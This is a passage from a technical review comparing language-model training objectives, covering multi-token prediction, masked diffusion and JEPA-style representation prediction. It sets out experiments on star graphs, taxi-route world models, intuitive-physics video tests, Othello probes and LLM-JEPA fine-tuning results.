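Supplying the true next token helps here, although it enables the cheat on star graphs. The difference is that every star graph is new and appears in the question, whereas the Blocksworld graph never changes, so a model can store it in its parameters. Much of the difficulty in Blocksworld lies in combining routes the model has learned separately. If training includes paths from A to B and from B to C, but none from A to C, a next-token model often fails to infer that C is reachable from A.

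Zhong and colleagues measured this on random graphs with 100 nodes. When a route required joining stretches of known paths, next-token prediction found a correct one 63.8% of the time, and the enhanced version 72.6%. For the hardest routes, the scores were 30.8% and 43.8%. They argue that the extra layers learn which node follows which, so an error in predicting the second node can teach the main network that the node before it also leads towards the goal.

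The advantage depended on the size of the model. On graphs with 300 nodes, a plain two-token model scored 50.1% on the first kind of journey, compared with 56.2% for a next-token model. The two-token model did better only after the researchers made the representations larger. Perhaps a small model can't represent everything both predictions require.

### Making the extra prediction easier

Zuhri and colleagues argue that predicting exact tokens far ahead is too hard to be a useful training objective. Their alternative, token-order prediction, adds an output that ranks the whole vocabulary by how soon each token will next appear. In the small graph, the ranking after 5 should be 7, 3, 6. A model that predicts only that 3 and 6 are coming up gets partial credit, which may be why this was the only method to solve every star graph in their tests. It also used no more parameters than next-token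 prediction on that task.

On ordinary tests, the improvement was much smaller. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with token-order prediction scored 68.7% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, compared with 67.4% for next-token prediction and 65.9% for parallel heads. After further training on maths, it scored two points higher than next-token prediction on GSM8K and one point lower on the harder MATH problems. Its largest gain was on the TriviaQA quiz, where it scored 30.9%, compared with 24.3% for next-token prediction. Quiz questions require little planning, so the method may help mainly by improving learning in general.

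Gerontopoulos and colleagues instead insert extra tokens, called registers, into the training text. Each register predicts a token several places ahead. The ordinary tokens can't attend to the registers, so developers can leave the registers out when the model generates text. GPT-2, which was pretrained only on next-token prediction, solved various star graphs after fine-tuning with this method.

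They also fine-tuned larger models on worked solutions to maths problems. These are the GSM8K scores after training on the test's own training set and on up to two million additional examples:

| Model and training data | Next-token | Parallel heads | Registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, original set | 38.9 | 40.7 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 2B, larger set | 69.0 | 69.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, original set | 66.4 | 66.6 | 67.9 |
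| Llama 3 8B, larger set | 87.3 | 86.4 | 87.6 |

Registers helped each time, and doubling the amount of ordinary fine-tuning to match their computation did not produce the same gain. But registers added at most about three points, while the larger set of worked solutions added 20 to 30. These models had all been pretrained on next-token prediction, so the results concern how to fine-tune a model rather than which objective to pretrain it with.

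### Good routes from an inconsistent map

A model can produce better plans without having a consistent world model, an internal representation of the situation and how it changes. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, April 2026), by much the same group that ran the Blocksworld experiments, warns about this. It argues that multi-token training pulls together the representations of situations that lead to the same future. This helps when two routes have reached the same place, but it can also blur the distinction between different places.

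The simplest example has two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. A next-token model learned only the connections it had been shown. A two-token model also strengthened a nonexistent connection from A to D, because D leads to E just as C does. In larger graphs, predicting four tokens instead of one raised the probability of a particular illegal step from about 0.003% to 0.01%. This is still tiny, but a single illegal step invalidates a route.

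They then trained models on taxi routes in Manhattan, where the model receives a start and a destination and must write a legal route:

| Measure | Next-token | Four tokens | Eight tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal routes that reach the destination | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| A probe finds the current location | 92.6% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Treats two routes to the same place alike | 10.8% | 11.9% | 11.4% |
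| Correctly tells different situations apart | 35.7% | 29.8% | 29.3% |
| Legal route after forced detours | 69.2% | 70.8% | 71.6% |

A model with a perfect map would score 100% on every row. The third row compares routes that reach the same junction and have the same destination. It measures how often a continuation the model generates after one route is also reasonably likely after the other. The fourth row compares routes that differ in current location or destination. It measures how often a continuation the model accepts for only one route is legal for only that route. Multi-token training made the current location easier to read from the model's representation but lowered the score on the fourth row.

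The low scores are partly due to the choice of test. The models trained on shortest routes, and the researchers counted a continuation as accepted only if its probability exceeded 1%. A model could have learned that a turn is legal and still give it a probability below 1% because few shortest routes use it. The forced detours are a more practical check, and there the differences between the three models are small enough to be due to chance. All three models failed on about 30% of the routes with detours but almost never on ordinary ones, so nearly perfect ordinary routes are weak evidence that a model has learned a complete map.

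The researchers reduced the problem by also training the model to predict its own later representations. With eight tokens, this raised the score after detours to 73.3%.

### Diffusion models can choose where to start

A masked diffusion model can solve a star graph another way. In the example, it can fill in the 3 first, by looking one step back from the goal, and then the 7, by looking one step back from the 3. Its training includes both orders, since random masking sometimes hides the 7 while the 3 is visible, and sometimes the reverse. The model therefore gets practice at each backward lookup separately, which ordinary next-token training doesn't provide.

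This would remove the need to look ahead without teaching the model to do it. Bachmann and Nagarajan achieved the same effect with next-token prediction by writing the answers backwards. They had to choose that order themselves, whereas a diffusion model can choose its own.

In Kim and colleagues' Sudoku experiments, the same diffusion model solved far more puzzles when it began with the cells it was surest of. Starting with the surest cells suits Sudoku because the visible numbers usually determine at least one cell. It offers no such advantage when every remaining choice depends on working out several others first. Kim and colleagues' proof about hard constraint puzzles suggests that no efficient method can solve some of these cases.

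There is little evidence so far that letting a model choose the order in which it generates tokens improves general reasoning. DiffusionGemma did worse at competition maths when it generated text by diffusion than when the same weights generated it from left to right. But it was first trained on next-token prediction, so it may never have learned to use other orders well.

### Do next-token models need the help?

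One reply from defenders of next-token prediction is that ordinary models already prepare for later tokens. The probes that predicted later tokens from GPT-J's middle layers are some evidence for this, although a context can make later words likely without any planning. In Gloeckle and colleagues' work on drafting, heads trained from the start were much more accurate than heads added to a finished next-token model. This suggests that the preparation is limited, since the finished model's representations apparently held less usable information about later tokens.

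Larger models can make up for some of this. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models on children's stories whose characters had invented two-token names, then tested whether the models could complete a name they had already seen. Small next-token models were far worse at this than models trained to predict two tokens ahead, but the difference disappeared at about 100 million parameters. Next-token models also improved with size on binary trees, but did not improve at all on star graphs.

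It therefore matters whether ordinary text is more like the tree or the star. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that writing a story has the same problem as the star graph, because an author may need to know the ending before choosing the beginning. The inconsistent gains from multi-token prediction suggest that ordinary text usually gives a model enough easier examples to learn from. But the models in these experiments mostly predicted only two to four tokens ahead, or a few words, so the results can't show what a model would gain from having to anticipate the end of a story.

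The other reply is that a model can plan in writing. Asked for the path from 5 to 6, it could first write "6 comes after 3, 3 comes after 7, 7 comes after 5" and then copy the path in the right order. Each step is a single lookup, which a model learns well from next-token prediction. It could also try the path through 2, reach its end at 1, and go back.

Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that checking and backtracking can help a model that predicts well but sometimes slips. They argue that these methods can't recover a plan from a model that never learned to predict the difficult step. That seems right for a model trained only on finished answers. But if the training text includes the working, that step is no longer difficult to predict. The GSM8K results are consistent with this, because more worked solutions helped far more than predicting further ahead.

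Written reasoning takes extra tokens, and the model must know what to write. In a tree with ten two-way choices, trying every path could mean writing out 1,024 of them, while tracing back from the goal takes about ten steps. Next-token training will teach the shorter method if the text demonstrates it. Otherwise the model has to discover it another way, such as through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

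## Does predicting in representation space give a better model of the world?

JEPAs trained on video can detect some physically impossible events that other models miss, and one of them has planned the movements of a robot arm. Predicting representations may not be the reason, because the models compared usually had different training data too. Next-token models can also learn to represent the situation a text describes, at least in simple games.

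### LeCun's argument

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, set out the case for JEPAs. He made much the same case in the slides for a 2026 lecture at Brown University (LeCun (2026), in *World Models*). The argument has five premises:

1. To act well in unfamiliar situations, a system needs a world model, so that it can predict what its actions would do before it takes them.
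2. Nobody can predict the world in full detail. Leaves move chaotically in the wind, some objects are out of sight, and other people make their own choices.
3. A generative model, which predicts the data itself, must predict every detail, including the unpredictable ones.
4. A learner should therefore turn its observations into an abstract representation and predict only that, which lets it ignore irrelevant detail.
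5. Text contains too little information about the physical world, so the learner needs video and other sensor data.

The third premise depends on the kind of data. A next-token model can give "tea" and "soup" separate probabilities, so it doesn't have to choose one. A video model can't list every possible next frame, because even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has over 10³⁰ possible versions. A model trained with squared error to output a single frame averages the likely frames into a blur. LeCun's slides use this blur as evidence against generative models, citing work from 2016. Diffusion models can avoid this averaging, so the premise is more convincing as a claim that trying to predict unpredictable detail wastes effort.

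LeCun accepts that generative prediction "works great for text". His case against language models therefore rests mainly on the first and last premises. He says that agents built on language models choose actions without predicting their consequences, and The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026) quotes him calling the models "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". (LeCun has a commercial interest in the question, as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is developing JEPA-based systems.)

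To support the last premise, LeCun estimates that a language model trains on 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text, while a child's optic nerves carry 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes in the first four years. Raw bytes are a poor measure of information, since most of what we see at one moment is what we saw the moment before. If the premise is right, it supports training on video with any objective, including pixel prediction.

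### How a JEPA learns

In V-JEPA, the part of the loss that makes the prediction, f, consists of two networks, a context encoder and a predictor. The part that supplies the representation to match, g, is a third network, the target encoder. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe how the three learn together:

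1. The training program hides large blocks of a short video, usually in the same place in every frame.
2. The context encoder turns the visible part into representations.
3. The predictor uses these to estimate the representations of the hidden part.
4. The target encoder processes the full video and supplies the representations that the predictor should have produced.
5. The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the two. Training changes the context encoder and the predictor to reduce it.
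6. Each parameter of the target encoder then moves slightly towards the matching parameter of the context encoder. Its new value is α times its old value plus (1 − α) times the context encoder's value. If α is 0.999, it moves a thousandth of the way at each step.

The danger is collapse, in which the encoders give every video the same representation. LeCun divides the ways of preventing this into two families.

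V-JEPA uses the first, distillation, in which the target encoder is a slowly changing copy of the context encoder. Training never adjusts the target encoder directly to make prediction easier, a restriction that *From Alignment to Prediction* (Dutta, Vyas and Roy, 2026) writes into the loss as a "stop-gradient". This makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out, because producing the same representation for every input would still give a loss of zero.

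The second family, information maximisation, penalises collapse. One version adds a variance term to the loss, which keeps each number in the representation varying across inputs, and a covariance term, which stops the numbers from duplicating each other. A newer method, SIGReg, pushes the representations of different inputs towards a bell-shaped distribution that is equally wide in every direction. LeCun's slides present LeWorldModel, a JEPA trained with SIGReg. According to *Pre-Read* (2026), a description of a talk by two JEPA researchers, LeWorldModel learns stably from raw pixels and is competitive on control tasks.

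None of these methods specifies which details matter. The JEPA objective favours details the model can predict, which may not be the ones someone needs. For example, the outcome of a collision is often more important than the colour of a wall, but the colour is easier to predict from one frame to the next.

### V-JEPA and impossible videos

Psychologists test what infants know about objects by showing them two similar scenes, one of them impossible, and measuring how long they look at each. Garrido and colleagues adapted this method for V-JEPA. In one of their examples, a ball rolls behind a screen and never reappears. The model encodes the first frames of a video and predicts the representations of later ones. They define surprise as the distance between these predictions and the representations of the actual frames. The model is correct if surprise is higher for the impossible video, so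 guessing would score 50%.

Without any training for the task, the main V-JEPA model scored 98% on the IntPhys video set, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which learned by predicting hidden pixels, did little better than untrained networks. Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models that accept video, also did little better than untrained networks.

The researchers also broke down the results by type of violation, using five smaller V-JEPA models and 20 untrained networks. These are some of the average scores:

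| Violation | Test | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object vanishes | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| An object changes shape | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| An object vanishes | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| An object stays up without support | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| An object defies gravity | GRASP | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| An object defies inertia | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| An object vanishes | InfLevel | 72.1 | 52.5 |

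V-JEPA showed no significant gain on collisions or solidity, the principle that one object can't pass through another. It seems to have learned more about whether objects persist than about how they interact. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or that the model may need to act on objects to learn how they interact.

The comparison with language models is weak evidence about pretraining objectives. The researchers showed the language models both videos and asked which was impossible, because a model that outputs only text gives no comparable measure of surprise. The two language models also date from 2024, so we can infer little from their scores about current ones.

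The comparison with VideoMAEv2 is closer, but Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that it differed from V-JEPA in training data as well as objective. Their own experiments show that the same objective can succeed or fail depending on the videos. When they trained V-JEPA only on short clips of simple actions, such as throwing something, it scored almost at chance. When they trained it on tutorial videos, 128 hours of footage were enough for it to score over 70% on every property they considered.

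Garrido and colleagues nevertheless credit prediction in an abstract space, partly because hiding random pixels instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by only about five points. But all the models in that experiment predicted representations, so it can't show that a model trained to predict pixels from the same videos would have failed.

### Comparisons that hold the data fixed

*Rethinking JEPA* (2025) trained V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, and a variant called SALT on the same videos with the same training budget. SALT predicts the representations of a fixed encoder, which also removes the incentive to collapse. Both could detect impossible events, so the target representation doesn't have to develop alongside the predictor. But both predict representations, so the experiment doesn't test whether this is better than predicting pixels.

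Scores can also vary widely under a single objective. The largest V-JEPA 2 model scored 88.5% on IntPhys and 65.1% on GRASP, while the next largest scored 96.9% and 53.0%. A ten-point difference between two models is therefore weak evidence about their objectives.

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) made a more relevant comparison in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*. They trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, and compared it with an existing pixel-predicting model trained on the same collection. On IntPhys 2, a harder test than the original IntPhys, V-JEPA scored 50% and the pixel model 53%, both about chance. A difference between the objectives could still appear with more data or an easier test.

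More data didn't help V-JEPA 2 on a newer test, though. It scored 52% after training on over 1.7 million hours of video, while people score 96%. *IntPhys 2* (2025), which introduced the test and shares several authors with the V-JEPA study, found that V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2 and two pixel-predicting models all scored close to chance. The new videos have more realistic lighting, and some have a moving camera. These changes can make ordinary events hard to predict, so a large prediction error doesn't necessarily mean that something impossible has happened.

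A model's representations may still contain information that doesn't show up in its prediction errors. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) trained probes on several models' representations of the IntPhys 2 videos. With a probe that could combine information across frames, V-JEPA 2 scored 78.4% and VideoMAE, an earlier pixel-predicting model, scored 76.5%. The original V-JEPA scored 66.7%, VideoMAEv2 62.7% and V-JEPA 2.1 60.8%, so the ranking doesn't follow the type of objective. All these scores are multiples of 1/51, so the test probably had only 51 items, and V-JEPA 2's lead over VideoMAE may come from a single item.

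*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) used simpler linear probes. With V-JEPA 2's representations, the probes distinguished possible from impossible events about 58% of the time, which was better than with VideoMAEv2's representations or basic statistics about colour and movement. But according to the paper, the models differ in architecture and training, so the result can't isolate the effect of the JEPA objective.

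The best-controlled experiment uses moving fluids instead of everyday objects. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) compares six models with the same encoder, using three random seeds for each. One is a JEPA that learns to predict the representation of a later frame, and another predicts the fluid's velocities directly. The others include an untrained network, a model that sees only single frames, and a JEPA trained on artificial motion that doesn't follow the laws of fluid dynamics.

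The researchers preregistered three criteria for deciding whether the ordinary JEPA had organised its representation around physical quantities. The JEPA failed all three. Probes recovered some quantities more easily from the JEPA than from the untrained network, but the two models that had never seen real fluid motion did as well or better. If the researchers had tested only the JEPA and the untrained network, they might have concluded that the JEPA had learned some physics. The same mistake is possible with ordinary videos, where it is harder to build a control model that has seen everything except real physics.

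### Planning with V-JEPA 2

LeCun defines a world model by the ability to predict the effects of one's own actions, which is different from recognising an impossible event. V-JEPA doesn't meet his definition because it predicts what will happen next without taking any action as input.

V-JEPA 2-AC is a version of V-JEPA 2 that adds actions. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, V-JEPA 2 first trained on over a million hours of internet video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then handle objects with a Franka robot arm without data from that robot or training on the specific tasks.

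LeCun's slides describe how a system plans with this kind of model. It encodes the current scene and an image of the goal. The world model predicts the representation that would follow from an imagined sequence of actions, and the system searches for the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. V-JEPA 2-AC took about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a system that generated pixels took about four minutes under comparable conditions.

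This speed is an advantage of predicting representations, since the model doesn't have to render every future it considers, but it isn't evidence that the model understands the scene better. The robot recordings also supplied information that internet video lacks about the effects of actions, so the planning results can't be credited to the pretraining objective alone.

The survey also cites a study in which models trained to predict had representations that were more useful for choosing actions than those of models trained to reconstruct their input. It presents this as support for predicting in representation space. But a model can also predict future pixels, so the advantage could come from predicting the future rather than from predicting representations.

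VL-JEPA extends the approach to language by predicting a representation of text from an image or video. Dutta and colleagues say it improved the matching of images and text, but they give no figure. Better matching would be useful for search, but it wouldn't show that the model can predict how a scene will change.

### What next-token models learn from Othello

In the board game Othello, players place discs and turn over any of the opponent's discs trapped between their own. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that probes could then classify each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network.

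These probes were small neural networks, which might have computed the board state themselves. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that simpler linear probes also worked, with errors below 10%, if they classified discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

The model also uses this information. Researchers can edit its activations so that a probe finds a different board, for example one with a single disc flipped, and the model then changes the moves it predicts. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) repeated this with several variants of the game.

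They also trained one model on both ordinary Othello and a version in which the same tokens stood for different squares. The model formed much the same board from the two notations. Its vectors for the two boards had a similarity of only 0.03, on a scale where 1 is identical, but a single rotation at each layer raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors. This result is good evidence against the complaint that next-token prediction teaches only surface wording.

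Yuan and Søgaard repeated the Othello experiment with seven families of language model: GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on nearly 24 million artificial games, all proposed an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates ranged from 2.8% to 6.2%.

All seven models learned Othello by next-token prediction, so the study does not compare objectives. Some versions of BART and T5 had learned to restore corrupted text, but the researchers then trained them to predict next moves, like the others.

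Its evidence about representations is also weaker than the legal-move results suggest. Yuan and Søgaard found that they could map one model's representations onto another's with a similarity of 69% to 97%. This compares the models with each other rather than with the actual board, so two models that represent the board wrongly in the same way would also score well. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games. On the artificial games, models with that much training still chose an illegal move 24% to 38% of the time.

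Othello can't settle the dispute with LeCun because the moves completely determine the board, so there is none of the unpredictable detail that JEPAs are meant to ignore. Ordinary text leaves much of a situation unstated, and a model can write well about the situation without a consistent picture of it. The models trained on Manhattan taxi routes, for example, almost always produced legal routes but often failed when they had to take a detour.

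The two sides also mean different things by "world model". Chawla and colleagues count any internal representation from which one could reconstruct the state of the game. LeCun requires a model that predicts the results of actions. In Othello these definitions are close, since the moves are actions and the model updates its representation of the board after each one. A researcher could see what a move would do by adding it to the list of moves and reading the new board with a probe. This shows that next-token training can teach a model how actions change a simple world, but not that the model considers imagined moves before choosing one.

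### Training language models on actions

Developers can train a language model on data about actions without abandoning text generation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the order of the training sequences affects what an autoregressive model learns. The model learns to predict consequences when observations follow actions, and to choose actions when actions follow observations.

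*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model of the first kind, covering seven kinds of environment. Given the history of an interaction and an agent's latest action, the model writes what the environment will return, such as the response to a web search or a command. The model meets much of LeCun's definition of a world model, although it predicts the text itself rather than a representation. Only the data had to change. The paper doesn't show that the same method would work for video, where predicting every detail is much harder.

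*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that such success would be fragile. A sequence model learns which observations tend to follow others, while a world model learns how a hidden state changes when something acts on it. A sequence model could therefore predict familiar sequences accurately but fail when someone intervenes in a new way. The paper is right that low prediction error doesn't guarantee a good model of the underlying state. But the JEPA trained on fluids had no such guarantee either, even though it predicted representations.

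### Are language models a special case of world models?

Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, argues that the two sides have set up a false choice, because a language model already is a world model of a very limited kind. A world model has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function that gives the result of each action. For a language model, Dubois defines these as follows:

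- The state is the text so far.
- The only action is to add a token.
- The transition function returns the text with that token at the end.

The language model itself is the policy, which gives the probability of each action. This fits the formal definition, as would a program that typed random letters, but the transition function is trivial. It specifies that adding "tea" to "hot" gives "hot tea", but contains no information about drinks. Dubois acknowledges that all the content is in the policy. That undermines the comparison, because people want a world model to find out what an action would do before taking it.

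Dubois says this framing predicts that language models should develop internal representations of the world, and cites the Othello experiments as confirmation. The prediction doesn't follow, because the definition would fit equally well if the model's activations contained no trace of the board. The experiments are evidence about what next-token models learn, whether or not one calls those models world models.

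Dubois's second claim is that the objectives form a continuous spectrum, from next-token prediction through multi-token prediction, prediction of a summary of later text, and prediction of the model's own next representation, to JEPAs. He argues that the last step is the hardest because JEPAs need recordings of actions and their results, which are far scarcer than text. But V-JEPA learned from ordinary video with no record of actions. Dubois calls this a workaround, but his last step is more simply described as a change in both the objective and the data.

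The earlier steps on the spectrum change only what the model predicts. A model can learn to predict its own next representation from the same text used to train a next-token model, so researchers can test that part of LeCun's argument without video or robots.

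## Why is representation-space prediction harder for text than for images?

A missing word often has several plausible replacements with different meanings, and a standard JEPA must predict a single representation that covers them all. In one 2026 experiment, a JEPA trained only on text gave almost every sentence the same representation. Adding representation-space prediction to a token-prediction loss has improved some small models, but there is no good evidence yet that it could replace token prediction in a large language model.

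### One representation for several words

JEPAs do well on images, video and audio but have not become a standard way to train text models. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, explain this by a property they call conditional concentration, which requires that the possible representations of the missing part, given the context, lie close to one meaningful point. A small patch hidden in the middle of a blue sky is almost certainly blue sky. But "She ordered a" could continue with "soup" or "taxi", and no useful concept lies halfway between them.

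They divide the problem into three conditions:

- Predictability: The context must remove most of the uncertainty about the missing part. Neighbouring patches of an image tend to be similar. A hidden word might leave 3 to 5 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to choosing among 8 to 32 equally likely words.
- Non-collapse: Training must push the encoder to give different inputs different representations.
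- Low conditional variance: The possible targets must lie close to their average. The squared error has two parts, the distance from the prediction to this average and the spread of the targets around it. A better predictor can reduce only the first part.

In the tea-and-soup example, the best prediction was the average, +1/3, which leaves a mean squared error of 8/9. The encoder can reduce this error by moving the two words closer together. If it represents them as +1/2 and −1/2, the error falls to 2/9, and if it gives them the same representation, the error is zero. The loss falls even though the model is no better at predicting the word. Merging the two words would not lower a token-prediction loss in this way, because that loss is lowest when the model assigns each word its true probability.

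This explains well why a text JEPA might collapse, but the contrast with images depends partly on Dinh and Vo's assumptions. They prove that an image encoder does badly if it gives every context the same representation, but they assume that the target representations still vary. In their proof about text, the targets can merge too. If an image JEPA's targets merged in the same way, its loss would also be zero.

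### The image and text experiments

Dinh and Vo trained an image JEPA on 100,000 photographs and a text version, T-JEPA, on 100,000 English sentences. Both trained for 15 epochs with the same learning-rate schedule. T-JEPA had to predict the representations of hidden words, with one to five short spans hidden in each sentence, and had no token loss. These are the results on held-out data:

| Measure | Image JEPA | T-JEPA |
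|---|---|---|
| How well the context identifies its target among 2,048 candidates | Rises steadily | Never above 0.35 nats |
| Spread of possible targets at step 9,340 | 0.0059 | 0.0116 |
| Spread of possible targets late in training | 0.0017 | 0.0012 |
| Effective rank late in training | 4.7 to 4.85 | 1.57 |
| Average cosine similarity between inputs late in training | Below 1 | About 1 |

Effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the representations vary. A cosine similarity of 1 means two representations point in the same direction. T-JEPA's loss on new sentences jumped at step 9,340, and its representations then collapsed. The spread of its targets also fell, but only because the encoder was giving every input nearly the same representation.

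Dinh and Vo argue that unpredictable targets caused the collapse, since the first measure had already levelled off while T-JEPA's effective rank was still about 4.7. Their repeat runs make this order less clear. With five other samples of text, the representations were close to collapse for the first five epochs, and their cosine similarity stayed near 1 for almost all of training. Collapse could therefore have caused the low predictability.

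The comparison of spread is also uneven. For text, the researchers used a masked language model to generate 16 ways to fill each gap. For images, they added a little noise to the same photograph, which leaves the content of the hidden patch almost unchanged. The comparison therefore can't show that a hidden patch has fewer plausible contents than a hidden word.

To test how useful the representations were, they trained new models on three million sentences, froze them, and used their representations for other tasks. They compared T-JEPA with BERT and with three methods that learn by matching the representations of two versions of a sentence:

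| Training method | Film reviews | Whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.9 | 59.7 |
| Barlow Twins, words hidden | 64.3 | 45.6 |
| VICReg, words hidden | 63.1 | 43.9 |
| BYOL, words hidden | 50.2 | 34.3 |
| BYOL, words replaced | 61.8 | 44.0 |
| T-JEPA | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 |

T-JEPA also scored zero on two document-retrieval tests. It collapsed in these runs too, even though they used a lower learning rate, so a badly chosen rate probably doesn't explain the collapse. There was no equivalent test of the image model.

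Dinh and Vo point out that BYOL failed when words were missing but not when other plausible words replaced them, as one would expect if ambiguity were the problem. But Barlow Twins and VICReg did much better than chance even when words were missing. Both include an explicit penalty against collapse, which BYOL and T-JEPA lack. Much of T-JEPA's failure may therefore come from weak protection against collapse.

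The researchers reply that such a penalty doesn't make a missing word easier to predict. SIGReg, for example, keeps the representations spread out, but an encoder could satisfy it with variation unrelated to the context. They predict that T-JEPA with SIGReg would avoid collapse but still do much worse than BERT. BERT's large lead over Barlow Twins and VICReg makes this plausible, but the researchers leave the experiment to future work.

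### LLM-JEPA

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, kept the next-token loss and added a latent one. Their method needs two views of the same content, such as a description in English and the code that carries it out. The combined loss is:

next-token loss + λ × distance(predicted representation of the code, actual representation of the code)

The weight λ sets how much the latent loss counts. The representation of each view is the model's final vector at that view's last token. To predict the code's representation, the model processes the description followed by up to four special tokens, and the vector at the last of these is the prediction. A modified attention pattern prevents either view from attending to the other.

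Most of the experiments fine-tuned existing models. In the main dataset, NL-RX-SYNTH, the model turns a description into a regular expression, a compact pattern for searching text. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Model | Next-token loss only | With latent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions (NL-RX-SYNTH) | Llama 3.2 1B | 57.3 | 71.5 |
| Same | Gemma 2 2B | 33.7 | 43.1 |
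| Same | OpenELM 1.1B | 12.1 | 25.4 |
| Same | OLMo 2 1B | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| Same | Llama 3.2 3B | 74.6 | 77.2 |
| Same | OLMo 2 7B | 87.3 | 87.8 |
| Regular expressions (NL-RX-TURK) | Llama 3.2 1B | 22.5 | 30.9 |
| Database queries (Spider) | Llama 3.2 1B | 47.5 | 50.6 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | Llama 3.2 1B | 32.4 | 36.4 |
| Factual questions (NQ-Open) | Llama 3.2 1B | 20.1 | 21.6 |
| Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) | Llama 3.2 1B | 69.4 | 70.5 |

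The latent loss helped every time, but only a little when the ordinary model was already good. The smallest gains may also be partly due to tuning, since the researchers tried four learning rates for the ordinary loss, then up to 20 combinations of additional settings for theirs, and reported the best.

The latent loss seems to have improved results on regular expressions mainly by stopping the model from adding unnecessary symbols, so the large gains may not reflect a better grasp of the descriptions. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) sorted the mistakes that Llama 3.2 1B made after ordinary fine-tuning. The model answered about 890 of 2,000 questions incorrectly, and about 720 of those answers were too long. LLM-JEPA corrected 53% of the overlong answers but only 21% of the wrong answers that had the right length.

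Huang and colleagues also varied the weights of the two losses. Llama 3.2 1B scored 70.4% with equal weights and 57.3% with the token loss alone. It still scored 66.8% when the latent loss had a hundredth of the token loss's weight. When they removed the token loss, the model produced only empty answers. They conclude that the latent loss acts mainly as a regulariser.

Dinh and Vo cite the empty answers as support for their theory. This is weak evidence, because the latent loss doesn't train a model to generate text. LLM-JEPA also lacks the slowly changing target encoder that helps image JEPAs avoid collapse.

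There is less evidence about pretraining. When Huang and colleagues trained a model from random weights on the regular-expression data, the latent loss raised accuracy from 54.4% to 60.6%, counting any answer that began with the right expression as correct. They also pretrained models on groups of paraphrases, using one version to predict the representation of the next, then fine-tuned the models without the latent loss. Using the latent loss in pretraining raised accuracy from 56.6% to 57.8% on film reviews, where guessing would give 50%, and from 26.5% to 27.2% on reviews with five possible ratings. The improvement was consistent across runs, but the models learned neither task well, with or without the latent loss in pretraining.

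The need for paired data is a serious obstacle to pretraining on ordinary text, since most web pages have no second version. The method also roughly doubles the compute needed for training, although skipping the latent loss on three quarters of the batches did not reduce accuracy.

### Replay and masked views

Pu and colleagues found that LLM-JEPA could match the two representations almost perfectly and still give the wrong answer. Their variant, ER-JEPA, stores earlier training pairs and retrains on some of them at each step, using both losses. In fine-tuning tests with Llama 3.2 1B, it beat LLM-JEPA on all five datasets. With equal computation on NL-RX-SYNTH, ER-JEPA scored 83.7% and LLM-JEPA scored 68.8%.

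Most of this gain doesn't depend on revisiting earlier examples. Applying the extra loss to the current examples instead already gave 81.2% accuracy. The gain also doesn't seem to come from better latent prediction, since ER-JEPA gave more correct answers even though its paired representations were slightly less alike. Giving the same replay to a model trained only on next-token prediction would show whether the latent loss contributes anything.

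*DLLM-JEPA* (Nam, 2026) removes the need for paired data by making both views from the same text. A masked diffusion model receives a copy with 20% of the tokens hidden and predicts the overall representation of another copy with 70% hidden. The model also learns to restore the hidden tokens in the first copy, so training keeps the usual diffusion loss. The method uses a third more compute than ordinary diffusion fine-tuning.

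This design largely avoids the problem of ambiguous words. The model usually receives more of the text than the target encoder does, so it rarely has to predict content that only the target encoder receives.

Nam fine-tuned LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B on four tasks, and the extra loss improved results on all of them. In a stable setting, it raised LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 1.8 points over three runs. The largest gain in the main comparison was 18.7 points, but it came from a more aggressive setting in which the results of ordinary fine-tuning varied widely between runs.

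### Latent prediction with masked language modeling

LLM-JEPA and its successors mostly adapt models that had already learned language by predicting tokens. *Predict and Reconstruct* (Boukhari, 2026) instead trained two small text encoders from scratch on English Wikipedia. One used only masked language modeling, and the other added a JEPA loss, which required the model to predict the representations of longer hidden stretches of text.

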